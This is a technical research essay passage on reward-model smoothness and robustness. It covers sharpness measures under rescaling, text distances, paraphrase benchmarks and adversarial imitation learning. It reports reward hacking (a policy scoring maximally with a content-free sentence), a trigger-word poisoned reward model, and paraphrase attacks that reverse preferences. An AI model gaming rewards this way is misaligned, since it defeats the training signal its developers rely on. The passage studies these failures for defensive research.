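Rescaling can make a network look arbitrarily sharp, but not arbitrarily flat. Since v² + w² is never less than 2|vw|, no version of this reward model has a squared gradient below 2. A developer whose network has unbalanced weights can still lower its reported sharpness by rescaling them, without changing its rewards. Training with a penalty on the weight gradient can do this too. It would push (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), and the reported sharpness would fall by 98% while the reward model stayed the same.

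The policy is also a neural network, so the gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues depends on the scaling of the policy's weights.

### Moving the product of spectral norms

The product of the layers' spectral norms is supposed to measure sensitivity to inputs, not weights, but rescaling the hidden units separately can change it too. Multiplying a whole layer by α and dividing the next by α doesn't change it, because the two factors cancel.

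Suppose a reward model has two inputs, two hidden units, first-layer weights diag(1, 1) and head weights (1, 1), so its score is relu(x₁) + relu(x₂). The spectral norms are 1 and √2, and their product, 1.41, is also the true Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the matrices to diag(10, 1) and (0.1, 1), with norms 10 and 1.005. The product is now 10.05, although the function and its Lipschitz constant are unchanged.

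*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule. If multiplying an activation's input by c multiplies its output by cᵖ, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weight by cᵖ without changing the network's function. A hidden layer with 4,000 units therefore has 4,000 scales that we can change independently.

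Both 1.41 and 10.05 are valid upper bounds, so a certificate that uses 10.05 is still correct, but its bound is about seven times looser than one that uses 1.41. A developer can even tighten the bound by searching for the rescaling with the smallest product. This search can't produce a false certificate, because the bound can't fall below the true constant.

Comparing reward models by the product of their layer norms is less safe, and so is applying spectral normalization to a finished network. In this example, dividing each layer by its norm divides the whole score by that product. The steepest slope is then 1 in the balanced version and 0.14 in the unbalanced one, which looked rougher before normalization but is now seven times flatter. With a fixed KL weight, the two would train different policies.

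### A text model's inputs are made of weights

The true Lipschitz constant depends only on the function and the distance between inputs. If the inputs are images or a robot's joint angles, changing the weights can't change the constant without also changing the scores. A language reward model is different because its inputs are discrete tokens, so the score has no gradient with respect to them. Developers who want a gradient usually take it with respect to the embedding vectors that the model looks up for each token, but these vectors are themselves weights.

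Many transformers normalize the vector that enters each block and normalize once more before the reward head. This makes a further rewriting possible:

1. Multiply every embedding by c, including any position vectors that the model adds to them.
2. The first block normalizes its input, which removes the factor c, so it computes the same output as before. Multiply its output weights by c.
3. The model adds the block's output to the block's input. Both are now c times as large, so the sum is too. Repeat step 2 for every later block.
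4. The last normalization removes the factor c again, and the head receives the same vector as before.

Every score stays the same. (The match is exact only if we also multiply the small constant inside each normalization by c².) But the rewritten model gives an embedding e the score that the original gave to e/c, so its gradient with respect to the embeddings is c times smaller. With c = 10, a gradient of length 3 becomes one of length 0.3. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) note in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that vision transformers have a similar freedom, because a normalization step cancels the scale of the first linear layer.

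Training can easily satisfy a gradient penalty on the embeddings by enlarging them, without making the model less sensitive to text. The distances between tokens grow by the same factor, so dividing every distance by the typical distance between two embeddings would cancel the change. A developer can also ignore the embeddings and measure the difference in score between two fixed texts, which stays the same however the model is rewritten.

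Ono and colleagues added noise to the token vectors of a single reward model, so the embeddings had the same scale throughout. The same amount of noise would be a weaker test of a second reward model whose embeddings were ten times longer. Their certified distances, which concern changes to the head's weights, also depend on scale. If we double the internal representations and halve the head's weights, every certified distance halves. The order of the responses stays the same, but distances from two reward models are comparable only after dividing each one by the length of its model's head.

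The table below shows how each change affects these measures and some others explained in the next part. "Same" means the figure cannot change.

| Measure | Scale moved between whole layers | Hidden units rescaled separately | Embeddings × c | Score × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference between two fixed texts | Same | Same | Same | × c |
| Lipschitz constant in a fixed input space | Same | Same | Not applicable | × c |
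| Gradient with respect to embeddings | Same | Same | ÷ c | × c |
| Product of spectral norms | Same | Changes | Changes | × c |
| Weight gradient, Hessian trace, plain sharpness | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Last-layer relative sharpness | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Fisher-based sharpness, computed exactly | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

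### Sharpness measures that allow for rewriting

Researchers have responded to Dinh and colleagues by designing measures that rescaling can't alter. One is adaptive sharpness, which measures the effect of the worst set of percentage changes to the weights, rather than the worst shift of length ρ as plain sharpness does. In the two-weight reward model, changing w by a fraction a and v by a fraction b gives a score of vw(1 + a)(1 + b). For any given a and b, this score depends on the weights only through their product vw, so the versions (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same adaptive sharpness.

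Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this works for every reparameterization that only multiplies weights by constants, including the main ones in transformers. It doesn't remove the effect of multiplying the network's output by a constant, so they also try dividing the outputs by their standard deviation first.

Transformers can also be rewritten by rotating their weights. Attention compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change the dot product. Suppose the query weights and the key weights are both (1, 1), so the product is 2. A rotation can turn both into (1.41, 0), and the product is still 2. But for small percentage changes to the weights of total size ρ, the product can change by 2ρ before the rotation and 2.83ρ after it, so the two versions differ in adaptive sharpness. In *Hide & Seek*,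 da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that symmetries like this explain why sharpness has predicted so little about transformers. They redefine sharpness on a space where all equivalent sets of weights count as a single point.

Relative sharpness multiplies the curvature of the loss in one layer by the squared size of that layer's weights. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a simple formula for the last layer of a classifier. The same calculation works for a reward model. Let w be the head's weights, and let Δ be the difference between the internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The model predicts the choice with probability p = σ(w · Δ), and

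relative sharpness = ‖w‖² · ‖Δ‖² · p(1 − p).

Doubling Δ and halving w leaves the value unchanged, but rescaling hidden units separately still changes it. The value is 0.42 with Δ = (1, 1) and w = (1, 1), and 10.7 with Δ = (10, 1) and w = (0.1, 1), although the lead is 2 points in both cases.

The factor p(1 − p) matters more. It is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when the model is confident. If w and Δ point in the same direction, a 2-point lead for the chosen response gives a relative sharpness of 0.42, and a 10-point lead gives 0.0045. Relative sharpness is just as low when the model is confidently wrong. If it scores the *rejected* response 10 points higher, the value is still 0.0045, because p(1 − p) is the same for p and 1 − p.

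Fisher-based sharpness divides the loss's curvature by the Fisher information, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the weights change. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proves that this sharpness is the same for all equivalent sets of weights at a minimum, provided the Fisher information matrix has an inverse. But moving the two-weight reward model along the curve vw = 1 changes no prediction, so the information in that direction is zero and the inverse doesn't exist. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed this out for ReLU networks, and *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) studies the same problem in attention.

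Ahmed and colleagues instead use one Fisher value per weight, ignoring how weights interact. This causes another difficulty, because in ReLU networks with a loss like Bradley–Terry, the measure just equals the number of weights. When the two-weight model compares x = 1 with x = 0 under the Bradley–Terry loss, the loss's curvature in w and the Fisher information for w are both p(1 − p)v², so their ratio is 1. The ratio for v is also 1, so the total is 2 for (1, 1), for (10, 0.1) and for almost any other reward model of this form.

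In practice the figure does change under rescaling, because researchers add a constant to each Fisher value to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate changes somewhat. When the constant is much larger than the Fisher values, the measure becomes the ordinary Hessian trace multiplied by a fixed number. This may have happened in their experiments on handwritten digits, where the Fisher-based figure was about 500 times the trace at every batch size. They attribute the constant ratio to Fisher values that are similar across weights. Under either explanation, the Fisher-based figure added no information beyond the trace in those experiments.

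### Whether the repaired measures predict generalization

A measure can stay the same under every rewriting and still be useless, as the number of weights does. Researchers have mostly tested whether the repaired measures predict a network's error on new data. That error is distinct from vulnerability to overoptimization, but the two are related because a policy exploits a reward model by finding responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

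In the largest of these tests, Andriushchenko and colleagues did not find that sharper networks had more test errors, or even that the flattest networks did well.

- They measured 56 vision transformers with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Sharpness identified which networks had used dropout or a similar method in training, but not which ones were accurate. Without standardized outputs, the flattest networks tended to be the worst.
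- They took 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, most of them fine-tuned with different settings. On sketches and other unusual images, the flatter versions consistently made more errors.
- They took 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. All of them did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates on one set of trick sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

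The BERT result is the most relevant to reward models, which are usually fine-tuned language models too. The trick sentences test whether a model relies on shortcuts, such as labeling two sentences as agreeing because they share many words. Optimizing a policy against a reward model is a search for this kind of weakness, and sharpness didn't indicate which copies of BERT had it.

The learning rate may explain the CLIP result. Networks fine-tuned with a high learning rate tend to be flatter, but they also lose more of what the original model learned, so they do worse on unusual images. Sharpness was mostly tracking the learning rate, which can help or harm depending on the task.

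Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that no single measure can suit all data. They study a linear predictor that stores each coefficient as a product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while its worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The sum predicts error well when most of the true coefficients are zero, and the maximum predicts it better when they are of similar size. A developer would have to know something about the true function to choose between them.

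Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found the opposite of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. They trained the same image classifier in several ways, with ten matched random seeds each. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | Relative sharpness |
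|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.186 | 35 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.108 | 75 |
| Randomly rotated and cropped images | 88.6% | 68.8% | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| Rotated and cropped images with SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 0.014 | 4,971 |

The best network was more than 100 times sharper than the worst. Even SAM, which developers use to find flat regions, doubled the measured sharpness while improving everything else. SAM may be a good training aid, but this measure of sharpness doesn't explain why it works.

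The results don't show that sharpness is beneficial either. The standard networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, while the networks in the last row classified about 98% correctly. A network that fits its training data perfectly tends to be very confident on it, and confidence alone makes relative sharpness small. Much of the difference in the last column may therefore reflect how closely each network fits its training data. On a harder set of images, SAM alone made networks slightly flatter by one measure and still improved their accuracy.

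Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Moving the rings closer together made the networks sharper, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. A network has to be sharp where the right answer changes quickly, as in the earlier example of adding "not" to a medical instruction.

Some results are more favourable. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports strong evidence for a measure designed for one family of image networks. The measure is meant as a guide to generalization, not robustness, and the paper notes that a classifier's confidence can dominate the curvature near the last layer. Ahmed and colleagues found that flatter networks were mostly more accurate on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, however, the learning rate that gave the lowest sharpness also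 gave the lowest accuracy, 61%, compared with 81% for a network four times as sharp. They say training had not converged at that learning rate and that the measure is reliable only after convergence. Their theoretical bound doesn't settle the matter, because they describe it as favouring flat networks, but the formula becomes tighter as sharpness grows.

### Flat and confidently wrong

Adversarial robustness is closer to reward hacking, because an attacker searches for inputs that the network gets wrong. Walter and colleagues start from the fact that, in a linear model, stretching the input by 1% has the same effect as stretching the weights by 1%, so a loss that is flat when the weights change must also be flat when the input changes in the corresponding way. They extend this to the last layer of a deep network and derive a bound on how much a small change to the input can raise the loss.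 The bound gets tighter as relative sharpness falls, but it covers only a small neighbourhood of each input where sharpness has been measured.

One experiment multiplied the last layer's weights by numbers from 0.25 to 50, which changes the loss but not which class the network chooses. With large multipliers, the loss stayed almost constant through most of an attack and then jumped. The flat regions were too narrow to prevent the attacks from changing the network's answer. In a confident reward model, a large multiplier would make the loss smoother with respect to the weights but the score less smooth with respect to the inputs.

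Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness at each step of a ten-step attack. Sharpness rose at first, peaked near the boundary between two classes, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image into a large, flat region where the network predicted the wrong class with high confidence, which they call the "uncanny valley".

This is a problem for detecting reward hacking by looking for sharp regions. A policy might cross a sharp region early in training and then settle on bad responses in a flat one, where a check on the final policy would find nothing unusual. The comparison is only suggestive, because Walter and colleagues tested image classifiers, and a reward model has no decision boundary for a single response.

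Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in a published robustness guarantee. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over all the training data is zero, but the gradient for an individual example usually isn't. The guarantee leaves out these individual gradients. The counterexample can be restated in terms of preferences. Three people compare the same two responses, and two of them prefer response *a*. The best fit assigns a probability of 2/3 to *a* being preferred. The gradients from the three votes cancel, but none of them is zero. If the difference between the two responses' representations shrinks by 1%, the loss on a vote for *a* rises by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit in the published formula.

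The omission matters for trained networks too. In five image classifiers, Opazo moved the internal representation of each of 2,048 images by up to 0.3% of its length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed in every case. Opazo's corrected bound includes the individual gradient and does not change under the rewriting Opazo studies. However, the bound applies to internal representations, and extending it to inputs still requires a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network.

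### What training does to the weights

Defenders of sharpness measures can reasonably reply that Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp networks by hand, and that nothing in ordinary training favors such networks.

The two-weight reward model supports the reply. In a small gradient step, w changes in proportion to v, and v changes in proportion to w, so w² and v² change by the same amount and their difference stays nearly constant throughout training. If the weights start at (0.1, 0.1) and the model has to learn vw = 1, they end at (1, 1). If they start at (10, 0.01), they end close to (10, 0.1). Two reward models that start from the same weights will therefore probably remain comparable, but models that start from different weights may not be.

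Opazo's measurements support the same conclusion. Adding the same vector to the weights for every class leaves a classifier's predictions unchanged but can make the value of Walter and colleagues' formula arbitrarily large. A reward model with a single output can't be rewritten this way, but a language-model judge that chooses a verdict from a vocabulary can. In five normally trained networks, the value was at first only 10% to 12% above its minimum, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, reduced the excess further. Even so, another standard way of writing the same classifier doubles the value on average.

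Andriushchenko and colleagues found a matching pattern in small image networks called ResNets. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones had higher test error. Across all the groups combined, the correlation between sharpness and test error fell to 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. A developer could therefore have some reason to trust a comparison between two checkpoints from one run, or between reward models that differ in a single setting. But a shared training recipe isn't enough, because the copies of BERT had one and sharpness still failed to distinguish them. Early and late checkpoints also aren't fully comparable, because scores tend to spread out during training, which alone can change the sharpness.

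The reply also assumes that nobody trains on the measure itself. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, where one network in each pair scored 100 times higher on the measure. After a single training step with the measure in the objective, the two networks' predictions differed in every pair. In further runs, the objective rewarded a higher value of the measure, and a cap limited only the part that affects predictions. All five networks raised the measure by enlarging the part of their weights that doesn't affect predictions.

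## Which distance between two texts should smoothness refer to?

A Lipschitz constant has no value until someone chooses how to measure distance. Pixels and joint angles at least offer an obvious choice, but text doesn't. Consider three answers to the question of how many eggs are in six boxes of seven:

- A: Six sevens make 42.
- B: Six sevens make 43.
- C: Multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42.

B differs from A by one digit and is wrong. C is as good as A but shares only one word with it. A trustworthy reward model gives A and C nearly the same score and gives B a much lower one. Whether we call that model smooth depends on whether we treat B or C as closer to A.

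### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* recommends it for language models because the usual definition of a Lipschitz constant requires numerical inputs. If we count whole words instead of characters, B is one edit from A and C is five edits from A.

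To keep a paraphrase like C from changing the score by more than 1 point, we need a cap of 0.2 points per edit. The scores of A and B can then differ by at most 0.2, so the model can never predict that more than 55% of people prefer the right answer. A gap of 3 points between A and B requires a cap of at least 3, which allows the paraphrase to change the score by 15 points. No single cap on the slope per edit can both limit the paraphrase to 1 point and allow a 3-point gap between A and B. The true reward is itself very steep under this distance, so guarantees that assume a smooth true reward are of little use.

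In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained text classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in this sense. When classifying news articles by topic, their method certified correct answers for 38.8% of articles under any single-character edit and for 13.9% under any two such edits. Robustness to these edits is a sensible goal for topic classification, since a typo rarely changes an article's topic. But a reward model with the same certificate for answer A would be certified to treat 42 and 43 the same.

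Small edits can also change what a prompt asks for. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behaviour of domestic cats, which needs a completely different answer if "sleeping" replaces "hunting".

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a vector, usually taken from inside a neural network, and texts with similar meanings are supposed to have nearby vectors. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined how edits to a text change a language model's internal representations. Edits that changed the meaning had a larger effect than matched superficial ones, but rewrites that kept the meaning also had a large effect, sometimes larger than that of the changes in meaning. These edits mixed content with surface form, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate their effects. Still, it gives little reason to expect C to be closer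 to A than B is.

The reward model's own vectors have another problem besides their arbitrary scale. If the model represents A and B by the same vector, the distance between them and the difference in their scores are both zero. The pair then adds nothing to the measured slope, even though the model fails to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

### Sameness of meaning

Ideally, two responses would be close when they are equally good answers. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study the equivalent idea for classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a distance aligned with human judgment if every input is closer to all the inputs in its own class than to any input in another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because with one you could classify every new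 input correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest example.

We could define the distance between two responses as the difference between their true rewards. The true reward would then have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but if we could compute this distance, we wouldn't need a reward model.

With a misaligned distance, no radius of stability is right. A model that is stable only for changes smaller than one word may still score C very differently from A, while one that is stable under any five-word change has to treat B like A. Researchers therefore mostly collect pairs of texts that people would consider equivalent and measure how much the reward model's output changes between them, instead of defining a distance between all texts.

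### Rewording a benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the examples in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways. Some alterations use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate natural variation, for example by paraphrasing, adding typos, or translating the text into Spanish and back five times. The rest are specific to code, mathematics or safety. Quotation marks could reasonably make a response slightly worse, so *reWordBench* adds them to both responses in a pair and checks whether the reward model still prefers the better one.

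The transformations lowered accuracy for both large and small models among the ten leading reward models tested, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer is always in a box and the wrong one always follows a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy came from recognizing the box. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically, which matters for reinforcement learning because it uses the scores themselves.

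Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. With s as the human rating of response y, and y′ as a paraphrase of y written by a language model, they minimized

(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The second term resembles a gradient penalty, except that the paraphrases determine where the score should be flat. The table compares standard training with this method.

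| Category | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Fall in accuracy, excluding paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.9 → 8.3 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 17.1 → 8.9 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.1 → 5.8 points |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 21.9 → 16.6 points |

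The last column is the most encouraging, because the model trained only on paraphrases but also became more stable under the other transformations. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the penalty, helped less. Measuring stability alone can mislead, since a model that guessed at random would lose no accuracy under the transformations. In the safety row, the fall in accuracy shrank, but the new model was less accurate both before and after the transformations.

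The penalty also improved the responses that the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues used best-of-64 sampling, and separately fine-tuned a language model on responses selected this way. A language-model judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in every setting, by up to 59%. This is good evidence that consistency is a useful training aid, although the judge was the same model that had written the paraphrases and might favour its own style. Best-of-64 moves only about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger optimization.

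### Searching for a paraphrase that reverses the preference

A fixed list of transformations can miss the wording that misleads a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines instability by the worst case. A model is unstable on a correctly ranked pair of responses to a prompt if some change reverses the model's ranking but preserves the substance of both responses and the human preference between them.

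The paper looks for such changes in three ways:

- It finds the words whose embeddings have the largest effect on the score, asks GPT-4o to reword the text at those positions, and repeats this until the preference reverses.
- It adds a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading to the better response, and a note that the response is helpful and safe to the worse one.
- It adds a trigger word to the prompt. This applies to a reward model whose training data contained 10% deliberately poisoned examples.

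The second method may not preserve meaning, since a reader might reasonably mark down an answer that calls itself misleading. People also have to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, so the result of a stability test depends on who does the judging.

The paper detects reversals using a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a reward model's internal vector into a much longer, mostly zero vector in which each entry ideally represents a single concept. The method averages these entries over each response, takes the absolute difference between the two responses, and trains a small classifier to distinguish original pairs from altered ones. On a dataset about harmlessness, the classifier detected reversals caused by paraphrasing with 92% to 95% accuracy across four reward models. The same classifier using the raw internal vectors was 51% to 56% accurate, close to guessing. On questions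 about truthfulness, accuracy was 79% to 96% with the autoencoder and 68% to 82% with the raw vectors.

These figures show how well the method detects successful reversals, not how common instability is. The classifier also compares untouched text with GPT-4o rewrites, so it may partly be detecting the rewriting. A stricter test would include paraphrases that did not reverse the preference.

Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the reversals. One method learns a correction to the score from the autoencoder's entries. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the harmlessness data, it restored 81% of the preferences that added notes had reversed but only 21% of those that paraphrasing had reversed. It kept about 94% to 96% of the correct preferences on unaltered pairs.

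### Distance along a single response

Another option is to compare successive prefixes of one response, each one token longer than the last. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* introduces a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, which includes a penalty on differences between the scores of neighbouring prefixes. The aim is for each prefix's score to equal the expected final score given the tokens so far. The expected change at each step is then zero, but an informative token can still cause a large jump in the score.

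Answers A and B show why such jumps are necessary. They are identical until the last word, so their running scores are too. For their final scores to differ by 3 points, at least one score must jump by at least 1.5 points at the end. The penalty treats the later score in each comparison as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one, so it doesn't directly pull the two final scores together. It teaches the model to give the shared prefix a score between them.

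In a similar example from the paper, a response lists the Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The running score drops sharply at the error, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

In a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the method reduced the average squared step from 9.18 to 0.06. Accuracy on complete responses went from 92.6% to 92.5%, while accuracy when the model read only half of each response rose from 51% to 85%. A very strong smoothness penalty used alone cut accuracy on complete responses to 87.3%.

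The paper also reports results from training policies with PPO. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the smoother reward model in 33.7% of comparisons and the one trained with the standard reward model in 34.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The smoother reward model made training more efficient because it could also serve as PPO's critic, and one version used 27% less memory at its peak. Prefix smoothness helps locate errors and save computation, but in this experiment a much smoother score didn't produce a better policy.

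### Ignoring differences that matter

Reward models can also be too stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed this problem in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that can run backwards, so that its class scores and some leftover variables together determine the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the leftover variables of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. An attack on a standard network had a similar effect.

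They attribute the problem partly to the usual training loss, which doesn't encourage a classifier to use every relevant feature once a few are enough to predict the label. The Bradley–Terry loss is of the same type. If length and formatting identify most of the preferred responses in a dataset, this loss does little to make the reward also depend on whether the arithmetic is correct.

Making a network more robust can make it more invariant in this harmful sense. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were easier to fool with changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits by hand within that limit to make people read them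 as different digits, and succeeded 88% of the time. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the same answer for images whose correct label had changed.

Reward models for mathematics are similarly insensitive. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem statement changed the scores of solutions little, while changing numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. The scores depended more on whether a solution was coherent than on whether it solved the problem.

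### One-word errors

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example very close to answers A and B. One response correctly describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and another wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The model was smooth with respect to edits, but its predicted preference for the correct answer was only 50.2%. It scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

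Their benchmark, RM-Bench, measures this kind of failure. For most topics, the same language model writes a correct and an incorrect response, so the quality of the writing doesn't reveal which is which. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In "normal" pairs the styles match. In "easy" pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect one does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for a newer family of models, which can be compared with the best model in the original test:

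| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The 2024 model did worse than guessing on hard pairs and got only 28.4% of hard mathematics pairs right. Models have improved quickly since then, and the best score-based model compared in *Skill-RM* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 92.8% accuracy over the three levels. Style still matters, though. The language-model judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) was 8.8 points less accurate on hard pairs than on normal ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) changed a reward model's training to reduce its bias, which raised accuracy on hard pairs from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered it on easy pairs from 87.6% to 82.0%. One would expect this if the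 model had been relying on style to get easy pairs right.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* found paraphrases that reverse a correct preference in four models, including the one that averages 92.8%. Detecting subtle errors in a fixed set of responses therefore doesn't guarantee stability under rewording.

### Testing stability and sensitivity together

A useful test therefore needs pairs like A and C, where the score should barely change, and pairs like A and B, where it should fall. *DynaCF* (2026) tests only the first kind, by rewriting the preferred response in a different style and recording how much its lead changes and whether the preference reverses. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests both kinds on models that match captions to images. It reports the average change in score when a caption is paraphrased, the average drop when a caption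 becomes false, and how often the true caption scores higher than the false one.

The same figures would work for reward models. Suppose the score changes by 0.3 points on average when only the wording changes, and falls by 3 points when a correct answer becomes wrong. The ratio is then 10. Like the margin ratio described earlier, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. But it is an average, so developers should also report the share of correctly ranked pairs.

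Training on both kinds of pairs seems to work better than training on one. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make responses better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained a reward model to detect the difference. To train it to ignore irrelevant differences, they paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled them as tied. They preferred this to paraphrasing, which can accidentally change the content. With a 9-billion-parameter base model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%, and the model also did better on most of the transformations from *reWordBench*. Reward models trained on both kinds of pairs outperformed one trained only to detect changes in quality.

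Even a two-sided test can miss what a policy will exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution from 0 to 1. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks excellent on both sides of the test. Rephrasing a solution changed the model's score by only 0.01 on average, and changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it lowered the score by 0.85.

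Tiwari and colleagues then used the reward model's score to train a small language model on competition problems. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so the reward model had nothing to penalize. None of the test pairs had compared a solution with a sentence that only announces one.

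A second policy, trained against a different reward model, raised its average score on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64, while its accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. Rephrasing its solutions lowered the average to 0.47, so 43% of the gain came from wording alone. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had changed the scores of a larger reward model from the same family by only 0.02. The comparison is imperfect because the two reward models differ in size, but it suggests that a reward model can be stable on ordinary responses and unstable on those a policy learns to produce. Test pairs should therefore include responses from policies already trained against the reward model, as well as answers that avoid errors by leaving out the solution.

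## Do smoothness constraints help in imitation learning and design optimization?

Smoothness is hard to test on text, because there is no good way to measure the distance between two answers and the "true" reward usually comes from another network. Simulated robots avoid both problems. Their positions, speeds and joint forces are numbers, and the simulator computes the true return (the total reward over a run) from a formula hidden from the agent. Researchers can therefore train an agent on a learned reward and then check its true return. Design problems, such as finding DNA sequences that bind to a protein, allow a similar check.

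### A reward that learns to recognize an expert

Adversarial imitation learning starts with recordings of an expert and no reward function. A network called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the expert. The agent's reward depends on that estimate, commonly through

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)).

A pair with D = 0.1 earns 0.11 points, and one with D = 0.9 earns 2.30. The agent uses reinforcement learning to earn more points, the discriminator trains again on the agent's new behaviour, and the two steps repeat. Ideally, the agent ends up behaving so much like the expert that the discriminator can't tell them apart and outputs D = 0.5.

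A discriminator can also become too good at telling the expert's behavior from the agent's. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) gave it ten recordings per robot and kept every twentieth step, which left about 500 expert examples. A neural network can memorize that many, and the reward then becomes a set of narrow peaks with little between them to guide the agent. They argue that this is worst for off-policy agents, which reuse stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. These agents rely on a critic that learns partly from its own predictions for later steps, so a peak in the reward becomes a peak in the critic, and the policy is trained to move toward it.

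### Removing the gradient penalty

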